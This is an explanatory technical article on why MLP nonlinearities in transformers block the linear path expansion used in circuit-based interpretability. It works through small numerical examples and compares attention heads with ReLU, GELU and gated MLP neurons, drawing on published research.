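# MLP nonlinearities as an obstacle to linear circuit analysis of transformers

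## Transformer layers and the expansion of attention into paths

A transformer is the neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Training sets the network's weights, which can be billions of numbers arranged in matrices, but doesn't show what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work this out by tracing how the weights turn an input into an output.

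A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between token positions, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) rewrites attention-only transformers as a sum of separate paths from input to output, each of which a researcher can read from the weights. MLP layers can't be rewritten this way because each one contains a nonlinear function.

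### The residual stream

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding, in a matrix $W_E$. From there on, each position carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. If $a^{l}$ is what the attention layer in block $l$ adds at some position and $m^{l}$ is what the MLP layer adds, then

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

After the last block, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit real text, and is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens that came next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to probability spread evenly over 20 candidates.

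Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by multiplying the layer's result by another matrix and adding that back. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can therefore multiply the output matrix of an earlier layer by the input matrix of a later one. The product, which they call virtual weights, measures how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads, however many layers lie between them.

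The residual stream is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Most interpretability researchers suppose that it holds features, meaning properties of the input such as "this text is in French". Each feature has its own direction, and the stream's vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. In superposition, a model stores more features than the stream has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a readout along one feature's direction then also picks up any overlapping features that are active on the same input.

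### What an MLP layer and an attention head compute

An MLP layer applies one formula at every position:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}x + b).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and the constants $b$ turn the residual stream vector into a hidden vector, typically four times as long. Each coordinate of the hidden vector is a neuron, and its value at this stage is its pre-activation. The activation function $f$ (commonly ReLU or GELU, or a gated variant in many recent models) acts on each pre-activation separately. Then $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. Everything in the formula except $f$ is matrix multiplication and addition.

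An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. In the usual description, their results are stacked into one long vector and multiplied by a single output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products gives exactly the same output. The layer's output is therefore the sum of the heads' separate outputs, so it is enough to understand how one head works.

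A head has one part that settles where information comes from and another that settles what gets moved. For the first, it multiplies the vector at the current position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key is a score:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K.$$

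After division by a constant, a softmax over all the positions $j$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. For what gets moved, the head multiplies each $x_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the results using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out, the two matrices merge into one:

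$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

All the nonlinearity of the head is in the weights $A_{ij}$, which are computed by applying a softmax to products of two residual stream vectors. The rest of the head applies a fixed matrix to each $x_j$. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model on the same text, where the first records every attention weight and the second uses the recorded weights as constants. The head is then a linear function of its input in the second run. Much of circuit research depends on this technique, called frozen attention.

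A standard attention head lets us merge $W_O$ and $W_V$ into a single matrix for all token pairs, but some recent designs do not. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better performance from heads with a nonlinear gate between the two matrices, which prevents merging them. *RoVE* (2026) inserts a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Because a rotation is linear, the expansion still works, with one combined matrix for each distance.

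### Multiplying out a one-layer model

Take a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP, and leave out constant terms. Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$ as a vector with a 1 in that token's slot and 0 everywhere else, so that its embedding is $W_E t_i$. The logits at position $i$ are $W_U$ times the residual stream, and the residual stream is the embedding plus the outputs of the heads. Multiplying out gives

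$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\, \big(W_U W^{h}_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j.$$

The first term of this path expansion is the direct path, on which the embedding goes straight to the output. Each head then contributes one term. The matrices in brackets contain only weights, so computing them doesn't require running the model on any text.

A model small enough to do by hand shows the terms adding up. Let the vocabulary be two tokens, A and B, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input is A followed by B, and the question is what comes after B. There is one head. Suppose its query and key matrices give the position of B a score of 1.1 for A and 0 for B itself. Since $e^{1.1}$ is about 3 and $e^{0}$ is 1, the attention weights are 3/4 on A and 1/4 on B. Let the other matrices be

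$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the normal order of computation, the head adds 3/4 of (2, −2) to 1/4 of (−2, 2), which gives (1, −1). Adding this to B's embedding (0, 1) gives (1, 0) in the residual stream. Multiplying by $W_U$ gives a logit of 3 for token A and 0 for token B.

Now the same thing by paths. The direct path contributes $W_U$ times (0, 1), which is (1, 1). For the head, the combined matrix is

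$$W_U W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose left column is the effect of attending to A and whose right column is the effect of attending to B. Scaling the columns by 3/4 and 1/4 fills in the rest:

| Path | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path from B | 1 | 1 |
| Through the head, from A | 3 | −1.5 |
| Through the head, from B | −1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 |

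The total matches the ordinary run, and the table shows how each path contributes to it. The direct path contributes equally to both tokens' logits. The head raises A's logit more because it attends mostly to A and its combined matrix raises the logit of whichever token it attends to. The matrix's positive diagonal shows this effect without reference to any input.

Trained models can be nearly this plain. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models on sequences like "John Mary John", where the right continuation is the name that occurred only once. With one head the model split its probability about evenly between the two names. With two heads it was always right. One head's output lay closest to the sum of the two names' directions and the other's closest to their difference, correct name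 minus incorrect name, so that in the total the incorrect name roughly cancelled. (The split was not perfectly clean, since the second head also wrote a little along the sum.)

Elhage and colleagues could say what each kind of term can do on ordinary text. The direct path involves only the current token, so it can only hold statistics about which token follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A head term links an earlier token, the current token and the predicted token. In one of their models, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, raising the probability of the tokens they attended to, as the head in the example does. The expansion also explains some mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay". This is because one of its matrices pairs the earlier token with the current one and another pairs the earlier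 token with the prediction, but nothing in the head involves all three at once.

The matrices are still very large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the combined matrix of a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their grasp of such a model to understanding the weights of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully understood but far too large to keep in mind all at once.

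### What frozen attention leaves out

The model with frozen attention matches the real model exactly on the input that supplied the attention weights, but can diverge from it when that input changes. In the two-token example, if the vector at A's position doubles while attention stays frozen, A's contribution through the head doubles and the logits become 6 and −1.5. In the real model, the key at that position also doubles, which raises the score from 1.1 to 2.2 and the attention weight on A from 3/4 to about 9/10, so the logits are near 7.8 and −2.4.

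Freezing attention also doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call freezing a standard approach, which divides the study of a transformer into explaining its behaviour given the attention weights and explaining the weights themselves. The second part can be the more interesting one. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends on a later "Aunt". Tracing with frozen attention correctly shows that the model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced "Sally" by attending to the earlier "Sally", but this explains very little.

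The remedy is to expand the attention score as well. The score $x_i^{T} W_{QK} x_j$ is linear in each of its two vectors separately, so if both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In the "Sally" example, this expansion revealed heads that respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The method does not cover the softmax, which makes the attention each position receives depend on the scores of the others.

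### Deeper models and circuits

With a second attention layer the multiplication produces longer products. For one head per layer, leaving the attention weights out of the notation,

$$W_U\,(I + W^{2}_{OV})(I + W^{1}_{OV}) = W_U + W_U W^{1}_{OV} + W_U W^{2}_{OV} + W_U W^{2}_{OV} W^{1}_{OV},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and stands for skipping a layer. The last term is the path through both heads, which together act like one new head. Two layers of 12 heads have 169 paths: the direct one, 24 through a single head and 144 through a pair.

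Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activity with zero or its average and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Zero is the simpler choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that it is arbitrary and that there is no reason to treat it as neutral for the model. Elhage and colleagues ablated paths in a two-layer model. When they froze the attention weights and removed all the two-head paths together, the model's predictions got only slightly worse. With the weights frozen, this test could not measure how first-layer heads affect where second-layer heads attend, and in the same model that influence was essential for continuing repeated sequences.

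A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for some particular behaviour. The usual test of a proposed circuit is faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compute it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

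where $m$ is a score for the behaviour, such as the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated one 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. A high value shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour. As *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out, it does not show how far the intact model depends on the circuit, since other components may make up for its removal.

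Real transformers also apply layer normalization before each layer. This subtracts the mean from the residual stream vector, divides the result by its standard deviation, and applies learned scales and offsets. Researchers fold the fixed parts into the neighbouring weight matrices and hold the divisor at its value for the given input, which makes normalization linear too, up to a constant.

Each expansion above relies on one property of matrices. For any matrix $W$ and any vectors $u$ and $v$,

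$$W(u + v) = Wu + Wv.$$

The residual stream is the sum of everything written to it so far, so applying a matrix to the stream gives the same output as applying it to each contribution separately and adding the results.

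## Why an activation function blocks the expansion into paths

The usual argument that MLP layers resist path expansion starts from the fact that the expansion relies on additivity, which activation functions lack. A neuron applies its activation function to its combined input, so its output doesn't split into one term per path, and a stack of MLP layers doesn't multiply out into a list of paths. Attention layers do multiply out if their attention weights are frozen. The claims about neurons hold up well against the obvious objections, but the contrast with attention is weaker.

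### A neuron's output is not the sum of its paths

The activation function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Put one ReLU neuron after the attention head in the two-token model of the previous section. Give it input weights (1, −1), which makes its pre-activation the first coordinate of the residual stream minus the second. On the input A followed by B, the three paths deliver the following:

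| Path | Vector in the stream | Contribution to the pre-activation | ReLU of that contribution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from B | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Through the head, from A | (1.5, −1.5) | 3 | 3 |
| Through the head, from B | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |

The neuron receives +3 from token A and −2 from token B, so it outputs ReLU(1) = 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, has the same problem, giving 0.84 for the combined input and 2.95 for the sum of the separate outputs.

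ReLU is sometimes additive. If the neuron received contributions of +3 and +2, adding them before or after applying ReLU would give 5 either way. With two contributions and no constant term, additivity fails exactly when one is positive and the other is negative. A neuron that receives input from a dozen heads and every earlier layer will rarely get contributions that all have the same sign.

There are other rules for dividing the neuron's output of 1 between the two tokens, but they disagree. Adding A's contribution first and then B's takes the output from 0 to 3 to 1, so A gets 3 and B gets −2. Adding B's first leaves the output at 0, and adding A's then raises it to 1, so A gets 1 and B gets 0. Averaging the two orders gives A 2 and B −1. The shares add up to 1 in each case, but they can't be computed from the weights alone, because they depend on what else reached the neuron on that input.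 If another path had delivered −1, the neuron would have output 0 and A's +3 would have had no effect.

Fully accounting for a neuron's output requires computing that output for every subset of the neuron's input contributions. In GPT-2 small, a neuron in the first block receives 13 contributions, one from the embedding and one from each of the block's 12 attention heads, which form 8,192 subsets.

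### No other pair of separate functions works either

Perhaps the output is still a sum of separate functions of the inputs, just not the same function each time. We would then need some $g$ and $h$ such that the neuron's output always equals $g(a) + h(b)$. A very simple neuron rules this out. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1, depending on whether some feature is absent or present, and let the neuron compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$:

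| $a$ | $b$ | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is the logical AND of the two features. Now take the output at (1, 1), subtract the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and add the output at (0, 0). For the neuron this mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For any function of the form $g(a) + h(b)$ it is

$$[g(1)+h(1)] - [g(1)+h(0)] - [g(0)+h(1)] + [g(0)+h(0)] = 0,$$

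because every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. So no choice of $g$ and $h$ reproduces the neuron.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses this four-corner difference as a general test for whether two inputs interact, and gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ as an example of a function that can't be written as a sum of separate functions of each input. According to *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), such interactions arise in a feedforward network at hidden units with nonlinear activation functions, and later layers carry them to the output.

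An approximate split might be good enough in practice, but the same mixed difference limits its accuracy. The mixed difference combines the values at the four corners, so if an additive function were within $e$ of the neuron at each corner, its mixed difference would be within $4e$ of the neuron's, which is 1. An additive function's mixed difference is always 0, so $e$ is at least 1/4. The function $a/2 + b/2 - 1/4$ reaches this limit, with an error of 1/4 at all four corners.

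Computing an AND is useful to a network. The one-layer attention-only model described earlier couldn't raise the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also raising that of "keep … in bay". Let $a$ be 1 when a head has found "keep" earlier in the text, and let $b$ be 1 when the current token is "at". A neuron that computes the AND of $a$ and $b$ can raise the logit of "bay" only when both are 1. The nonlinearity that blocks the expansion into paths therefore also lets the model get this phrase right.

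If a layer had one neuron for each AND, a researcher could go through the neurons one by one and write down the pairs, but covering all pairs of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that far fewer are enough. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. The next layer checks whether two particular features are both present by averaging over the neurons that read both. As long as few features are present at once, the errors from other pairs stay small, and the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights does approximately the same thing without training.

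These constructions are theoretical, and Shi and colleagues note that the widths required depend on how the inputs are encoded and how few are active. But small trained networks share neurons in a similar way. Shi and colleagues describe a network that had to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. After training, one neuron wrongly raised an output while another lowered it again. No single neuron in such a layer corresponds to any of the interactions the layer contains.

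### Stacked layers

Any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, since $W_2(W_1 x) = (W_2 W_1)x$. An activation function between the layers prevents this. For example, suppose the first matrix maps a number $x$ to the pair $(x, -x)$ and the second adds the two entries. Without an activation function, the result is $x - x = 0$ for every input. With ReLU in between, it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$, which no matrix can compute.

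More layers then add something that a single layer of the same width lacks. The function

$$t(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

needs two neurons, and between 0 and 1 its graph is a tent that rises to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it twice gives two tents side by side, with four straight pieces. A single layer of two ReLU neurons can bend its graph in at most two places, so it can't draw more than three pieces. Each further application doubles the number of tents.

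Attention layers can collapse into a single matrix, as plain matrices do. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) consider an attention-only transformer whose input is one token. The token can attend only to itself, so every attention weight is 1, and each layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix and adds the result back. Apart from normalization, which contributes one number per layer, even a 48-layer network is a single matrix on this input.

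### What the 2021 framework said about MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues discussed MLP layers mainly in an appendix, where they wrote that GELU prevents linearizing through MLP layers as they had through attention layers. They also pointed out how much of the expansion still holds.

In a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer, the pre-activations are still a linear function of the residual stream. Leaving out constants and normalization, the expansion is the one for logits with $W_{\text{in}}$ in place of $W_U$:

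$$\text{pre}_i = W_{\text{in}} W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_{\text{in}} W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j.$$

The matrices show how strongly each token excites or inhibits each neuron, either directly or when a given head attends to that token. The −1, 3 and −1 in the two-token example are the terms of this sum.

After the activation function, the computation is linear again, and the matrix $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ shows how each neuron's activation changes the logits. Suppose the neuron in the example has output weights (1, 0). Multiplying these by $W_U$ shows that each unit of activation adds 3 to the logit of token A. The neuron's actual activation is 1, so it adds 3 to that logit. If we had wrongly passed each path through the neuron separately, the results would have totaled 3 and added 9 to the logit.

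The expansion breaks at one point in a one-layer model and at every MLP layer in a deeper model, where researchers must also work out how the neurons of one layer affect those of the next. Elhage and colleagues still thought the general approach could work if researchers could find out what individual neurons represent. They had little success with this, except with some neurons about 5% of the way through the network that often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

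This was the position in December 2021. A note added to the paper's website in February 2023 still described the lack of progress on MLP layers as the paper's biggest weakness.

### Attention layers have the same form

An attention layer isn't linear either until a researcher freezes its attention weights, and nothing prevents a similar step for a ReLU layer. ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 otherwise, so one can write it as a gate times its own input. If $u_k$ is the vector of input weights of neuron $k$ and $v_k$ the vector of its output weights, an MLP layer without constants is

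$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, \big(v_k u_k^{T}\big)\, x, \qquad g_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_k^{T}x > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Compare an attention layer at position $i$:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_j.$$

Both are sums of fixed matrices, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. The matrix $v_k u_k^T$ has rank one, so it reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction. In the two-token example, the neuron's gate is 1. Holding it there lets the three paths contribute −1, 3 and −1, which add up to the correct output of 1. As with frozen attention, a frozen gate can give the wrong result when the input changes: without A's contribution, the frozen neuron would output −2, while the real one would output 0.

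*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves an exact version of this correspondence for the activation function SiLU, which multiplies a pre-activation $z$ by $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a token attends only to itself, with score 0, and to one constant extra token, with score $-z$. The softmax then gives the token itself a weight of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is $\sigma(z)$. If the head moves $z$ from the token and nothing from the constant one, its output is $z\sigma(z)$. Every SiLU neuron is therefore an attention head that moves a single number and, unusually, can attend only to its own token and the constant one. Rescaling SiLU can bring it within about 0.02 of GELU everywhere, or arbitrarily close to ReLU.

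So "MLP layers are nonlinear and attention layers are linear" can't be the reason why one yields to path expansion and the other doesn't. Perhaps the difference is one of quantity. The figures for GPT-2 small are as follows (its activation function is GELU, whose gates can take any value between 0 and 1):

| | Attention heads | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 12 | 3,072 |
| Rank of each unit's matrix | 64 | 1 |
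| Pairs of units across two layers | 144 | 9,437,184 |
| Numbers to freeze per layer, 100 tokens | 60,600 | 307,200 |
| Numbers to freeze per layer, 1,024 tokens | 6,297,600 | 3,145,728 |

The number of values that must be frozen doesn't explain why MLP layers are harder to expand into paths than attention layers. Each neuron has one gate per token, while each head has one attention weight for every pair of tokens it can connect, so the number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length. In GPT-2 small, the two counts are equal at 511 tokens. At the model's full context length, freezing an attention layer requires recording about twice as many numbers as freezing an MLP layer.

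The number of separate maps differs far more between attention heads and neurons. A person can check which of a layer's 12 attention-head matrices copy tokens, but two successive MLP layers have about 9.4 million neuron-to-neuron paths. Over all 12 layers, there are about $7 \times 10^{41}$ paths through at most one neuron per layer, compared with about $2 \times 10^{13}$ through at most one head per layer.

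That comparison makes attention look somewhat simpler than it is, because a head's matrix holds much more than a neuron's. Splitting each head into 64 rank-one pieces would give 768 pieces per layer, only a quarter of the number of neurons. But all 64 pieces of a head share the same attention weights, so they switch on and off together and one can study them as a unit, whereas each neuron has its own gate.

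A researcher can also study where a head attends ($W_{QK}$) separately from what it moves ($W_{OV}$). But a ReLU neuron uses the same vector $u_k$ to set its gate and to compute the value that the gate multiplies. In Huben and Morris's construction, this shared vector corresponds to a head with identical query and value weights.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of 9.4 million paths between neurons explains little even when every number in it is correct. If each neuron stood for one recognizable thing, the problems above would not matter much, because someone could label the 3,072 neurons of a layer and follow the strong connections between them.

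### Normalization is nonlinear too

Nonlinearity alone doesn't stop path expansion. Layer normalization is nonlinear, because its divisor depends on the whole residual stream vector, but it interferes with the expansion much less than an MLP layer does. It multiplies the entire vector by one number, whereas an MLP layer applies thousands of different factors. As Elhage and colleagues observe, one can move a single number past all the matrices in a path, so normalization rescales all the paths through it by the same factor and keeps their proportions the same.

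The common factor still causes errors when a researcher removes a component and assumes the factor won't change. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured these errors in GPT-2 small. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token by holding the factor fixed, then compared this estimate with the real change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the real effect.

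They also found that GPT-2 can do without the division. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant, one normalization step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement (replacing all of them at once irreparably damaged the model). In the four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, the loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) on a filtered set of texts was between 0.03 and 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model. On unfiltered texts, the largest model's average loss was 130 because it failed badly on a very small number of them. In the altered GPT-2 small, the 49% error fell to zero.

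Removing normalization did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching, although many researchers had expected it to. This method uses derivatives to predict the effect of swapping one activation inside the model for another. Most of its error presumably comes from the nonlinearities that Baroni and colleagues left in place, which are the attention softmax and the GELU in the MLP layers.

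### How far from additive a trained layer is

The AND neuron and the two-token model show that additivity can fail badly. How badly it fails inside a trained model is an empirical matter, and Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, measured it for one MLP layer of GPT-2 small, layer 8. They first approximated the layer's input matrix by 1,536 units, each of which reads a few coordinates of the layer's input and adds a vector to the pre-activations. If $h$ is the full vector of pre-activations and $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the contributions of two units, their interaction is

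$$\Delta_{ij} = \mathrm{GELU}(h) - \mathrm{GELU}(h - c_i) - \mathrm{GELU}(h - c_j) + \mathrm{GELU}(h - c_i - c_j).$$

This is the four-corner difference with the rest of the layer's input left in place. The ratio is the typical size of this difference over 8,192 tokens, after multiplication by the layer's output matrix, divided by the geometric mean of the two units' own effects. A unit's own effect is the change in the layer's output when that unit alone is removed. If the ratio is 0, the two units' effects add. The ratio is 1 for the AND neuron with both features present, and about 1.4 for A's and B's contributions to the neuron in the two-token model.

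In GPT-2 small it was much lower. Yan and colleagues computed it for all 8,128 pairs among the 128 units with the strongest effects. The mean was 0.093, the median 0.089 and the maximum 0.221, and only four pairs reached 0.2. Nearly every pair interacted a little, but none nearly as strongly as the inputs of an AND.

This supports treating the layer as roughly additive, but I'd hesitate to rely on it too heavily. Each ratio pools 3,072 neurons and thousands of tokens, so a pair could drive an AND in a few neurons, or on a few tokens, and still get a low score. Small interactions also add up. If a unit's interactions with its 127 partners in the sample were unrelated to each other, and the units were about equally strong, the interactions together would be about $0.093 \times \sqrt{127} \approx 1.05$ times the size of the unit's own effect. They may well cancel more than that, but we can't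 tell from a pairwise average. The result also comes from a single layer of a small, old model.

### What MLP layers add to attention

Even if attention heads and neurons have the same form, Cirrincione (2026) argues formally in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* that transformers need MLP layers to create directions outside the span of the original token embeddings (the set of all their weighted sums). On his account, no stack of attention layers can do this. He also argues that adding each layer's output back to the residual stream is generally enough to prevent rank collapse, in which repeated attention makes the vectors at all positions point in the same direction. Earlier theory had credited MLP layers with preventing this collapse.

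The point about rank collapse is plausible, but the claim about the span is wrong. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a head's matrix $W_{OV}$ turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1). Multiplying by this matrix is enough to put the head's output outside the span of the two vectors. The claim also contradicts Cirrincione's own theorem on rank collapse, under which attention plus the residual stream almost always increases the number of independent directions among the token vectors when there is room for more. That would be impossible if attention couldn't leave their span.

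His other argument, that a stack of attention layers responds linearly to very small changes in its input while GELU introduces curvature, doesn't distinguish attention from MLP layers. Every smooth function responds linearly to very small changes, including an MLP layer with GELU. Attention also has curvature, which is why frozen attention gave the wrong logits in the two-token model once the vector at A's position doubled.

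MLP layers still have a narrower advantage when there is only one token to attend to. In that case, the result of Ndubuaku and colleagues reduces an attention-only model to a single matrix and a few normalization factors, so it has almost no means of computing an AND of two features of that token, which an MLP layer does easily. This advantage also largely disappears if the attention layer has a constant token to attend to, as in Huben and Morris.

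Ndubuaku and colleagues also tested how much the difference matters in training. They trained attention-only models and standard transformers on up to 105 billion tokens, mostly of synthetic text rich in reasoning, and compared their losses in three ways:

| What the two models had in common | Extra loss without MLP layers | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 0.47 | 60% |
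| Training computation | 0.26 | 30% |
| Number of parameters | 0.006 | 0.6% |

With the same number of parameters, the attention-only model had 20 layers and the standard one had 4. The last row comes from two pairs of training runs that agreed closely. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end of training and finished behind the attention-only one. On ordinary web text the gap was larger, at 0.04, and most of it came from tokens that were hard to predict from the preceding text. Extra attention layers made up for nearly everything the MLP layers had contributed, but the models had at most 87 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

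An attention-only transformer has no activation functions to block the expansion into paths, but that doesn't make it easy to interpret. A model with 20 layers of 8 heads each has about $10^{19}$ paths, and each path holds only for the attention weights of one input.

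## ReLU, GELU and gated linear units

The examples so far used ReLU or GELU, but most recent language models use gated linear units (GLUs), which multiply two linear projections of the input, usually after passing one through a smooth function. The product makes a model harder to trace because the paths into a neuron interact more strongly than they do with ReLU or GELU. The smooth function also makes tracing harder because it leaves almost no neuron at exactly zero, so fewer paths contribute nothing on a given input.

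### Three activation functions

ReLU, GELU and SiLU each multiply the pre-activation $z$ by a gate that depends on $z$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z \cdot [z > 0], \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z).$$

The bracket is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution falls below $z$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function.

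| $z$ | GELU gate | GELU output | SiLU gate | SiLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.00003 | −0.0001 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| −0.5 | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 3.93 |

ReLU's only nonlinearity is the switch at zero. While a ReLU neuron's pre-activation $z$ stays positive, doubling it doubles the output. The gates in GELU and SiLU change gradually with $z$, so neither function is exactly linear over any range, although both behave almost like ReLU far from zero. Their outputs can also be slightly negative, down to −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU.

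SiLU is the $\beta = 1$ case of Swish, the family of functions $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) points out that Swish is linear when $\beta = 0$, where it equals $z/2$, and close to ReLU when $\beta$ is large.

### What the product changes

A GLU layer computes

$$\mathrm{GLU}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(f(Wx) \odot (Vx)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each neuron takes a gate input from $W$ and a linear input from $V$, applies $f$ to the gate input only, and multiplies the results. In a GLU, "gate" usually refers to the whole activated branch $f(Wx)$, which can be any size, rather than a factor between 0 and 1. With SiLU as $f$ the layer is SwiGLU, with GELU it is GEGLU, and with ReLU it is ReGLU. Leaving $f$ out gives a bilinear layer, which Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*,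 analyse directly from its weights.

A SwiGLU neuron with gate input 2 and linear input 3 outputs SiLU(2) × 3, or about 5.3. Doubling both inputs gives SiLU(4) × 6, or about 23.6, which is 4.5 times as much, compared with 2 times for a linear function and 4 times for a quadratic. Tripling both inputs multiplies the output by 10.2, compared with 9 for a quadratic. This roughly quadratic growth occurs only when the gate input is positive. With gate input −2 and linear input 3, the output is −0.72, and doubling both inputs shrinks it to −0.43.

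(Normalization keeps the whole input vector at roughly the same length, so everything can't double at once. But a single feature can grow, and if it feeds both inputs of a neuron, the neuron responds in this way.)

The linear input also determines the sign of the neuron's output. With gate input 2 and linear input −3, the neuron outputs −5.3, so it subtracts 5.3 times its output vector from the residual stream. A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector, and GELU and SiLU neurons can subtract at most 0.17 and 0.28 times theirs, respectively. A SwiGLU neuron has no limit in either direction.

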